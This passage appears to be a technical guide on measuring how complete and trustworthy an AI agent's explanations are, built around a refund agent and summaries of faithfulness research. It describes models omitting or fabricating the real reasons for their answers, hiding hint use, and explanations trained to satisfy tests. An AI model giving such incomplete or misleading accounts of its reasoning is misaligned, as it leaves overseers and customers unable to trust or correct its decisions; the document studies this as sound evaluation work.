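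The matchers disagreed most on hints that gave a professor's supposed opinion. The combined matcher accepted 97.3 percent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 53.9 percent. A typical disputed text said that the professor had suggested B and that, after careful analysis, the model also arrived at B. Young considers both readings defensible. The stricter reading is better for a driver list, because the model had changed its answer after seeing the hint, and a text that gives only the model's own analysis as the reason omits that change. The choice of matcher also affected how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B was first of 12 with the combined matcher and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

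A shop that uses a language model as its matcher should give it one explanation and one list item at a time, and ask it to quote the words that match. Two people can check the matcher by labelling a random sample without seeing its verdicts. The sample should cover every item on the list, since a matcher can be reliable for dates but poor at recognising a vague reference to a customer's history. For comparison, the matcher in Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 93.6 percent of 500 explanations. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reported 80 percent agreement with their own labels. Young's comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which of the three matchers was most accurate.

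The labelled sample also lets the shop correct its totals. If the matcher finds a share *s* of the real mentions and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the explanations without one, then

corrected rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the matcher flags 30 percent of explanations as mentioning earlier refunds, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 25 percent.

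### Planting a cause

Reruns can miss a driver that nobody thought to edit, so a driver list may itself be incomplete. A planted cause avoids this problem for one item, because the tester inserted it and can see its effect. The refund shop could run the test as follows:

1. It picks a fact that shouldn't affect refunds, such as a note in the customer's profile that the customer once complained to head office.
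2. It runs each request without the note and with it, and keeps everything else the same.
3. It selects the requests where the agent approved without the note and refused with it.
4. It checks whether the explanation of each of these refusals gives the note as a reason.
5. It divides the number that do by the number selected. This is the *disclosure rate*.

Suppose the agent approves 200 requests without the note and refuses 60 of them with it. If 15 of the 60 explanations cite the note, the disclosure rate is 15/60, or 0.25. Some of those refusals may be due to chance. If a second run without the note produces 6 refusals, the note probably caused about 54 of the 60. The rate becomes 15/54, or 0.28, assuming none of the chance refusals cite the note.

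The shop should also report how often the note had an undisclosed effect, which happened in 45 of the 200 requests (22.5 percent). An agent that responds to the note once in 200 requests and hides that response has a disclosure rate of zero, but it does less harm than the agent in the example.

The result applies to that kind of note in that position. It doesn't measure how complete the agent's explanations are in general, because the agent may be more or less likely to report other influences.

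### How often models disclose planted causes

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers ran a version of this test by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. When training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

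Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The hints included a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer before, and an answer key supposedly obtained without permission. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were not strongly related to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher rate isn't evidence that models have become more likely to disclose hints.

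The type of hint affected disclosure about as much as the model did. Models disclosed a supposed answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 35.5 percent of the time. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A shop that plants only blatant causes could therefore overestimate how often its agent discloses ordinary ones.

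The score also depends on which text the shop keeps. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in about 87.5 percent of cases and in their final answers in about 28.6 percent. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but they were told to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to discuss hints in their final answers. The sentence the refund agent sends to the customer may similarly omit something in the stored reasoning, so the shop should score the two separately.

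Agents collect much of their information through tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (August 2026), Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested whether that affects disclosure. They planted signs of a user's preferences, such as political leanings, before asking a question on which people disagree. The signs appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. They checked the reasoning, without the answer, for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user, and separately checked the answer without the reasoning.

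All 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool, and also less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The tool effect ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Each question had only two sides, so some answers could have matched the user's preference by chance, but the comparison between the message and the tool result is fairly convincing because the wording was identical in both. The refund agent found the three earlier refunds in a raw purchase history, which is where omissions are most likely if it behaves like these models.

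Gema and colleagues tried to make the models more open by instructing them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, with mixed results. They measured how often an answer followed the preference without any acknowledgement of this in the reasoning. The gap in this rate between tools and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because undisclosed influence through messages had increased. A shop that tries such an instruction should therefore look at both rates, not just the gap.

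Hao and colleagues planted the cause in the model's own reasoning and then asked the model to explain itself. They requested lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which the model almost always included a particular item, here Einstein. Then they inserted a thought into the reasoning, written in the first person, that told the model to leave Einstein out. The "plausible" version said that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The "extreme" version said that he was human and that the model hated humans. Finally, they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein, and sorted the replies into three classes:

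- **Disclosure** gives the inserted thought as the model's reason.
- **Fabrication** gives a specific but different reason, for instance that Einstein did most of his work before the 20th century.
- **Evasion** gives no specific reason, for instance that there are many great scientists to choose from.

| Model | Item still listed, extreme | Disclosure, extreme | Item still listed, plausible | Disclosure, plausible |
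|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted thought, the models listed the expected item more than 99 percent of the time, so the thoughts clearly influenced the lists. The disclosure rates are harder to interpret because they seem to cover every reply, including those where the model listed the item anyway and had no omission to explain. DeepSeek-R1 listed the item in 43.6 percent of the plausible cases, so its disclosure rate among real omissions could be as high as 63 percent (35.3 divided by 56.4). The same correction hardly changes the results for the extreme cases, giving at most about 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 19.5 percent for Qwen3-235B. In the sample conversations that Hao and colleagues published, the instructions also told the model that its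 reasoning was private, which may have encouraged it not to disclose the thought.

The refund explanation doesn't fit any of the three classes because it gives a specific reason that had some effect but leaves out the one that had a greater effect. A shop that adopts this scheme needs a fourth class for partial disclosure.

All the models in these tests were open except Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's study. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't read their full reasoning text. The results may not hold for the closed models that many companies rent.

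### What an omission shows

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a model's explanation leaves out a planted hint. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written reasoning can mislead and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They would still use it for communication and monitoring, but want researchers to verify it before drawing conclusions about how a model works. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any short text must omit some of what influenced a large network, so a missing hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false.

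To support this, they applied other tests to reasoning from three small models that had failed the hint test. In many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting it did so in up to 60 percent. The reasoning had therefore influenced some of the answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

They also sampled many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* responses disclosed the hint. If *n* responses followed the hint and *c* of those disclosed it, the chance is

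1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. For a professor's opinion, one model's figure approached 0.9 with 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase as a sign of incompleteness, since a truly unfaithful model would presumably continue to omit the hint.

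That inference is weak. If 4 of 20 responses disclose the hint, a random sample of five of them has a 0.72 chance of including at least one disclosure, regardless of why the other 16 omit it. The test shows that a model can disclose the hint, but the reader of a decision record normally gets only one explanation.

Their main distinction is still sound, as the refund case shows. The date had some effect on the refusal, so the explanation is incomplete but probably not false. If the agent had cited the price, which had no measurable effect, the explanation would have been both incomplete and unfaithful. Counting omissions can't distinguish these cases, so the shop also has to test the reasons the explanation gives.

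### Explanations that list everything

The easiest way to get a perfect completeness score is to mention everything. If the refund agent copied ten facts from the case file into its explanation, including the date, the fault, the price and the earlier refunds, the explanation would score 1.00 on both the policy list and the driver list, but the customer could not tell which of the ten mattered.

But Young found no consistent relationship across models between the length of reasoning and how much it disclosed. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest reasoning and had the second-highest disclosure rate, while OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest and ranked tenth of 12. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) finds that training models to reason more briefly doesn't always reduce how much their reasoning helps an observer predict their answers to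 similar questions. A shop can therefore discourage padding without necessarily losing important reasons.

One remedy is to penalise irrelevant reasons. *Relevance* is the share of an explanation's stated reasons that are on the list. Analysts often combine it with completeness in a single figure, twice their product divided by their sum. On the driver list, the ten-fact explanation has a completeness of 1.00 and a relevance of 0.20, which gives 0.33, while the original explanation has 0.50 and 1.00, which gives 0.67. The penalty correctly puts the original explanation ahead, but it would also lower the agent's score for mentioning the fault, which is irrelevant to the driver list but essential to the policy list. The shop should therefore count a reason as irrelevant only if it appears on none of the lists it has declared.

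A length limit is simpler, but it caps the score. If the agent may give only one reason, it can't score more than 0.50 on a list of two drivers. The shop can correct for this by dividing the score by the highest one possible within the limit. Giving the earlier refunds as the reason would have earned the highest weighted score, 0.70, so the original explanation gets 0.30/0.70, or 0.43.

Two other measures avoid counting mentions and test the stated reasons as a group. They come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for language models that highlight the passages behind their answers. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the probability of the action when the tester removes all the stated reasons together. *Sufficiency* is the drop when the tester keeps the stated reasons and removes everything else, so a low value is better. Applying them to written explanations requires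 turning each reason into an edit of the observation. The refund reruns already supply the figures, if the facts other than the two drivers had no effect:

| Explanation | Completeness (drivers) | Relevance (drivers) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 |
| Date and earlier refunds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 |
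| Ten facts, including both drivers | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Because the tester edits the reasons together, these measures handle interactions better than the weighted score. But they give the two-reason explanation and the ten-fact one the same score, so the shop still has to compare explanations of similar length or report relevance as well.

A *minimal sufficient explanation* is the smallest set of reasons that still produces the action when the tester removes everything else. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* credits Khan and colleagues with proposing such explanations in 2009 for programs that plan sequences of actions. The shop has to decide how reliably the reasons must produce the action. With the earlier refunds alone, the agent refused 60 percent of the time. The earlier refunds are therefore the minimal explanation if the shop requires a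 majority of reruns, but the explanation must also include the date if the shop requires 80 percent.

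## Scoring trustworthiness

Completeness measures what an explanation leaves out. Someone who relies on the explanation also needs to know whether its contents are true and whether they would lead a reader to expect the wrong thing. An explanation can pass one test of this and fail another, so the shop needs several separate checks:

| Check | Question | Refund explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Do the factual claims match the stored observation? | 1 of 1 |
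| Drivers | Did the stated reasons change the action in reruns? | 1 of 1 |
| Fit | Do the stated reasons lead to the recorded action? | Yes |
| Prediction | Does a reader predict changed cases better with the explanation than without it? | No |
| Confidence | Do its forecasts come true as often as it claims? | No forecast to score |

### Claims, reasons and the action

The shop splits the explanation into factual claims and checks each one against the observation. "The request came after the 30-day window" is one claim, and 34 days is more than 30, so the score is 1 of 1. If the agent had added that the photo showed no fault, that claim would conflict with the photo. If it had added that the customer dropped the item, the observation could neither confirm nor refute that claim. The shop should count uncheckable claims separately from false ones, since they may be true.

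A claim can have a real source and still be false. Wang and colleagues record a claim's source separately from whether that source supports the claim. They call content that has a source but isn't supported by it an "attributable hallucination". For example, the agent might read the correct purchase date but miscalculate the item's age as 43 days. The log would show a real order as the source of that figure, but the purchase date in the order would contradict it.

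The observation can also be wrong. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a fraud detector that gives a payment a risk score of 0.62 from out-of-date data, when correct data would have given 0.85. The payment falls below the threshold for review, and the record accurately describes the data the detector used. To catch such errors, the shop has to compare some of its observations with an independent source, such as the payment provider's records.

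The driver check is the relevance score from the previous section, calculated on the driver list alone. The purchase date passes if the shop's cutoff keeps it on that list.

For the fit check, the shop treats the stated reasons as a rule and checks whether the rule produces the recorded action. The rule "Refuse late requests" produces a refusal, so the explanation fits.

An explanation that gives no testable reason could pass all three checks. For example, "We reviewed your request carefully and could not approve it" contains no reason that can be tested, so a poorly designed formula could give it full marks. The shop should report how many claims and reasons it tested, and fail any explanation that offers none.

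A reason can also fit one decision and conflict with the next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The stated principle matched the first choice, so it took the swapped case to show that the principle did not reliably predict what the model would do.

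### How a true reason can mislead

A customer who hears only about the 30-day window will expect a refund if they ask after 10 days, but the agent refused 12 of 20 such requests in the reruns. Although nothing in the explanation is false, a reader will assume the stated reason was decisive, when the earlier refunds were enough to cause most of the refusals.

A prediction test measures this effect. Researchers call the underlying property *simulatability*, meaning how well an observer can predict what a system will do. The shop could run the test as follows:

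1. It chooses changed versions of the case before anyone reads the explanation.
2. It runs the agent on each version several times and records the actions.
3. It shows one group of readers the original case, the action and each changed case, and asks them to predict what the agent will do.
4. It shows a second group the same material and the explanation, and asks the same question.
5. It subtracts the first group's accuracy from the second group's.

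The readers who get no explanation are the control. Many changed cases are easy to predict even with no explanation, and without a control the explanation would get credit for those correct predictions.

The existing reruns are enough for a small example. Suppose one group of readers gets no explanation and expects the agent to do the same thing again. A second group knows only about the window and expects a refund at 10 days. A third group reads a fuller explanation: "I refused mainly because of the three earlier refunds, and partly because the request was late." The score for each prediction in the table is the share of the 20 reruns that it matches.

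| Changed case | Refusals in reruns | No explanation | Window only | Fuller explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 10 days ago | 12 of 20 | Refuse: 0.60 | Approve: 0.40 | Refuse: 0.60 |
| No earlier refunds | 4 of 20 | Refuse: 0.20 | Refuse: 0.20 | Approve: 0.80 |
| Price 20 euros | 18 of 20 | Refuse: 0.90 | Refuse: 0.90 | Refuse: 0.90 |
| Photo removed | 18 of 20 | Refuse: 0.90 | Refuse: 0.90 | Refuse: 0.90 |
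| Average | | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The original explanation lowers accuracy by 0.05, and the fuller one raises it by 0.15. These results depend on what the control group assumes. If readers in that group study the policy and blame the window themselves, they also score 0.60, so the original explanation makes no difference.

Mayne and colleagues divide the difference by the largest improvement possible, because a control group that already does well leaves little room for an explanation to help:

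normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This gives −0.05/0.35, or −0.14, for the original explanation and 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, for the fuller one. No explanation could score above 0.43 here, because the agent doesn't always do the same thing in the same case. Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two models by running them repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, the ceiling was 77.8 percent and the measured gain was 35.6 percent, so the model's randomness accounted for less than half of the shortfall from 100 percent.

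The changed cases have to stay close to the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss a model that rates a hummingbird as heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. Asking the reader whether the model would rate a pea as equal in weight to a dollar bill is a poor test, because the reader would have to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Their own study used real cases from existing datasets that differed from the original in at most two features. The shop could search its archive for requests that differ in one or two facts, which would also avoid the unrealistic combinations that editing can produce.

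### Explanations that give away the answer

The earliest tests of this kind for written explanations used *forward simulation*, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines as predicting a model's output from the input and the explanation. In *counterfactual simulation*, an observer sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the model's output for a changed input.

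A weakness of forward simulation is that the explanation may contain the answer. A reader who sees "I refused because the request was late" can predict the refusal without learning anything about the agent. To correct for this, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small language model to act as the reader and had it predict each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it could predict the output from the explanation alone, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated how much the explanation improved the predictions, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averaged the two figures with equal weight.

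Suppose 90 of 100 refund explanations leak the decision and raise accuracy by 0.20, while the 10 that don't leak it lower accuracy by 0.10. The ordinary average is a gain of 0.17. The adjusted score is (0.20 − 0.10)/2, or 0.05, because the two groups have equal weight.

The correction made a large difference. One model that Hase and colleagues tested judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The simulated reader predicted its output 93.7 percent of the time when given the explanations, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points, mainly because the non-leaking explanations misled the reader. Hase and colleagues don't regard leaking as a fault in itself. They estimated that 85 percent of people's explanations leaked the answer on a set of common-sense questions, and 97 percent did on the sentence task.

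Such high leakage rates weaken the correction, because if 97 percent of explanations leak, half of the adjusted score depends on the remaining 3 percent. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that very frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging.

Changing the case largely avoids the problem, because an observer who knows that the agent refused the original request still can't be sure whether it would refuse a different one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) introduced this counterfactual version for explanations by large language models. It measured only how accurately observers predicted with the explanation, so Mayne and colleagues added Hase and colleagues' control, which measures accuracy without the explanation.

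### What recent prediction tests found

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of original and changed cases. The tasks ranged from diagnosing heart disease to predicting which employees would leave. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as readers. Every model's explanations raised the readers' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for a normalised gain of 11 to 37 percent. The average gain was 6 percent on moral dilemmas and 43 percent on diabetes cases.

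Explanations can help on average even when some are harmful. In roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five readers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. A shop that reported only the average would miss these cases.

The gain also doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of its own reasoning. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. The difference was positive in all five model families, and they see it as evidence of self-knowledge. But because another model's explanation helped nearly as much, a good prediction score doesn't prove that an explanation came from the process that made the decision.

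Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a different method and found no sign of self-knowledge. They trained two small models to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour, each on data about itself or about the other model. Each model learned to predict the other as accurately as the other learned to predict itself. The two studies tested different abilities in different models, so their results don't flatly contradict each other, but any advantage from self-knowledge seems small.

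Karvonen and colleagues also studied behaviours that arose without a planted cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this error in only 1 of 30. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether proposed edits would change such behaviours. Opus did no better with any of three tools that read a model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the edited feature and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly connected the two in only 0.6 percent of cases. Knowing what is active inside a model may therefore help little in predicting what would change its behaviour.

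Most of these studies use language models as readers because human readers are expensive. To compare the two, Hase and colleagues acted as readers for 600 examples. Their scores for individual explanations correlated only moderately with the model's (0.29), although they and the model agreed better on which explanations leaked.

Model readers can also score well without explanations because they make some of the same mistakes as the model being explained. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of models that classify text, for example by a person's profession. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always chose the correct class would score 0.50. On several datasets, model readers scored above 0.70 without seeing any of the classifier's predictions or explanations, which means they shared at least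 40 percent of its mistakes. Adding explanations made little difference, and sometimes their content hardly mattered. One method described dentists in terms of teeth and dentistry, while another used scholarship and professors as evidence against the profession, yet both led to the same average score of 0.712 on the relevant cases.

ConSim, an earlier test from 2025, replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent such shortcuts. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak what the labels mean. They wrote an explanation that only revealed which profession each label stood for, and it beat every real method of the same kind. They recommend always including such an explanation as a comparison, using several models as readers, and testing on more of the system's errors. Their readers were fairly small models that didn't reason before answering, so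 stronger models may use explanations better.

For the refund shop, the main danger is that a model reader shares the agent's tendencies. It might count earlier refunds against a customer, as the agent does, and so predict refusals that would surprise the customer. The shop should therefore choose a reader from a different model family and check a sample of its predictions against people's predictions.

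### Checking forecasts and confidence

Some explanations include a forecast, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this refusal will stand if the customer appeals." *Calibration* is how closely such percentages match what happens. The forecast has to be a number, because a statement such as "this refusal could be overturned" is compatible with any result and so cannot be scored. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) proposed scoring AI systems by standards that American intelligence agencies use for their analysts, one of which is to give absolute probabilities instead of vague possibilities.

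Suppose an agent records 50 explanations, each with 90 percent confidence that the decision will stand, and 40 of the decisions do. The observed rate is 80 percent, so the calibration gap is 10 percentage points. If the true rate were 90 percent, 40 or fewer would stand only about 2.5 percent of the time, so the agent is probably overconfident, though a larger sample would make this clearer.

The *Brier score* measures the error of individual forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the decision stood and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. For these 50 explanations it is

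(40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9²) / 50 = (0.4 + 8.1) / 50 = 0.17

Overconfidence accounts for only 0.01 of this score, the square of the 10-point gap. The other 0.16 would remain if the agent had given the correct average of 80 percent in every explanation, because that doesn't distinguish the decisions that will stand from those that won't. Suppose the agent instead gave 95 percent to 40 decisions, of which 38 stood, and 20 percent to the other 10, of which 2 stood. It would be as perfectly calibrated as an agent that always said 80 percent, but its Brier score would be 0.07 instead of 0.16. The shop should therefore report both the calibration gap and the Brier score.

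An agent's confidence in its decision is different from the reliability of its explanation. An agent could correctly forecast that 80 percent of its refusals will stand and still give the wrong reason for every one. In initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were more useful for prediction when the model expressed more confidence in its answer, but this correlation doesn't make confidence a substitute for testing the explanation.

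A decision can stand simply because nobody challenged it. Solozobov points out that wrongly suspended welfare claimants may have no practical way to appeal, so the records don't show the error. If few of the shop's customers appeal, its agent can correctly predict that nearly all refusals will stand, even if many are wrong.

The refund explanation contains no forecast, so the correct entry for this check is "not applicable". If the agent had given 90 percent confidence in its decision, the successful appeal would have resulted in a Brier score of 0.81. But one reversal is very little evidence about calibration, since one in ten such forecasts should fail even for a well-calibrated agent.

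### Anchoring explanations to outside checks

Solozobov argues that an agent's account of its own reasoning doesn't count as evidence until someone *anchors* it to checks that the agent can't write itself. He reasons that language models can cite a constraint that had no effect on what they did. He suggests three kinds of anchor: checks by the programs the agent calls, software that rejects output without the required fields, and controls that let the agent move to the next step only when it has met certain conditions. He would accept a structured record of the task, the policy consulted and the constraints checked instead of the model's full reasoning text.

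In the refund case, the anchors might be:

| Anchor | What it can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| The order system calculates that the item is 34 days old | The request was late | Whether lateness influenced the agent |
| The payment system blocks refunds after day 30 | The agent could not have paid the refund | Whether the block should apply to faulty goods |
| The software rejects a refusal with no entry for the item's condition | The agent made an entry | Whether the entry is true |
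| The software allows a refusal only after the agent opens the photo | The agent opened the photo | Whether the fault carried any weight |

Only the block on payments establishes a cause, because it determines the action regardless of what the model writes. The other anchors show that a fact was true or that a step took place. The shop could anchor its original explanation to the order system's calculation, and the whole record would be accurate, but the explanation would still leave out the influence of the earlier refunds. The rerun results, which the agent also didn't write, are the better anchor for a claim about what influenced it.

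Errors in the data also carry over to anchors. If the order system has the wrong purchase date, a check against it will confirm the wrong age. Whoever stores the results also has to protect them from later changes, or the agent's owner could adjust them to match the explanation.

Solozobov applies the same requirement to stated confidence, which he would tie to documented evaluations, agreement between agents, or calibration records that outsiders can audit. Calibration records are the strongest of these because they compare forecasts with results. Agreement between agents is much weaker if they run on the same model, since they may share its mistakes.

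Solozobov's argument is a theoretical extension of his earlier framework for fraud detection and compliance, and he has not tested it on working agents. He considers agents that delegate tasks to one another the hardest case, and expects the record of their reasons to be only partly recoverable even with his proposals. He also notes that a company can't force the provider of a rented model to reveal its internal checks. A single refund agent with a few fixed tools should be easier, because the shop controls the software around the model and can log every check there.

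### One average or several minimums

A manager may want a single figure for trustworthiness. In *Explanation as Evaluation*, Groth, Cochez and colleagues (2026) go further and define an AI system's performance as the combined quality of its explanations. Reviewers would rate the explanations on dimensions such as soundness, clarity and persuasiveness. The researchers intend this for fields that have no list of correct answers, such as scientific discovery.

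Their small demonstration shows that a combined score can hide disagreement. Language models rated an explanation that was deliberately sound and coherent but unclear and unpersuasive. Rating it from a lay reader's viewpoint, GPT-4o mini gave it 4 for soundness, 4 for coherence, 2 for clarity and 2 for persuasiveness. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it 3, 4, 2 and 3. Both sets average 3.0, although the models disagreed about whether the explanation's soundness was good. Including persuasiveness in the average is also risky, because a convincing style can then make up for a false reason.

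The refund explanation scores 1.00 for claims, drivers and fit, and readers who use it predict changed cases with an accuracy of 0.60. The average of these four scores is high, at 0.90. But if the shop instead requires every claim to be true, every stated reason to be a driver, and readers to predict better with the explanation than without it, the explanation fails.

Separate minimums are therefore better than an average for deciding whether to rely on an explanation. An average makes sense only where strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and a true claim about the date doesn't help a customer who draws the wrong conclusion from it. The shop can still use an average to rank explanations that have passed every minimum.

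Minimums can also reject good explanations. If each of five checks wrongly fails a good explanation 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 23 percent of good explanations will fail at least one. The shop can reduce these errors by testing more cases before rejecting an explanation that narrowly misses a minimum. It should also base each minimum on the harm a failure could do, set the minimums before seeing the scores, and keep the individual results. Blasch and colleagues rate each of their nine standards separately from 0 to 3, so a developer can see whether a system fell short on its sources or on its treatment of uncertainty.

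### Explanations trained or selected to score well

The simplest way for the shop to improve its score is to generate several explanations for each decision and keep the best, but the best one may have scored well by luck. Suppose a reader uses each of ten explanations to predict four changed cases, and each explanation helps so little that the reader is right half the time. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one explanation gets a perfect score is 1 − (1 − 1/16)^10, or about 48 percent. The shop should test the chosen explanation again on cases that were not used to select it.

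Selection also favours whatever the judge likes. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of explanations from online workers and found no clear relationship between the ratings and the leakage-adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Keeping the highest-rated explanations would probably produce more restatements of the decision.

Training the agent to write better explanations can have deeper effects, but the evidence is mixed. Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped a simulated reader, with a penalty for leaking. For one model, the share of leaking explanations fell from 86 to 75 percent, as intended. But under their more stable training method, only one of the four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant, an improvement from −15.8 to −10.1. The score was still negative, which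 means the explanations still misled the reader on average.

Karvonen and colleagues got better results by training models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models improved on new cases from a different source and on questions with planted hints, which the training had not covered. They came close to Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that saw the same transcripts. So models can learn something general about their own behaviour, at least when the training data comes from real reruns.

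Training the same models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had influenced it rose from 59 to 68 percent, but the smaller model did not improve. On other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak readers predict the models but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Anyone who tested the explanations with only a weak reader would conclude that the training had succeeded.

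A narrow test can exaggerate progress too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions. Similarly, the driving model trained by Foutter and colleagues produced more consistent text, but there was no clear evidence that the text controlled the driving.

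Training can also change the agent's decisions. An agent that refused every request would be easy to predict, so its accuracy score would rise even if its explanations were useless. Comparing the score with the control group's corrects for this, because readers without an explanation would soon predict the refusals equally well. The shop should still compare the agent's refusal rate before and after training, using the same stored observations.

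It should also keep some checks out of training, including new planted causes, unfamiliar changed cases and readers the agent has never been trained to satisfy. If the training score rises and the scores on these checks don't, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the test. Even if both rise, the result may not hold for an agent with something to hide. Mayne and colleagues tested models that had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and they describe it as an open question how faithfulness in that setting relates to faithfulness when a model tries to conceal its reasoning.

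## Measuring agreement with experts

The shop can also ask people who know its refund policy well what they make of the agent's explanation. A single question, such as "Do you agree with this explanation?", gives muddled answers. One expert may say yes because the request really was late, and another may say no because the refusal was wrong, even though the two hold the same view of the case. The shop should therefore ask about the action, the reasons and the link between them separately, with a written description of each rating:

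| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | Refund record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action right? | Wrong under the policy | Defensible, but worse than the expert's choice | The expert's own choice, or one as good | 0 |
| Are the stated reasons true? | An important fact is wrong | A minor detail is wrong | Every stated fact is right | 2 |
| Do the reasons support the action? | No | Only if something unstated is also true | Yes | 1 |

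The expert agrees that the 30-day window had passed but rejects the refusal, because faulty goods are exempt from that limit. The explanation doesn't address whether the item was faulty.

An agent can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. Suppose a customer returns an item with no defects after 34 days, and the agent refuses because of three earlier refunds. The refusal is right and the refunds are real, but they don't count under the policy, so the record earns 2, 2 and 0. A shop that compared only the agent's actions with the experts' would count this as full agreement.

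In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) evaluated business advice from four language models, with separate scores for agreement, quality of justification, practicality and respect for the stated constraints. The advice improved when people first cleared up ambiguities in the question. The largest gain was in respect for constraints, which a single overall score would not have shown.

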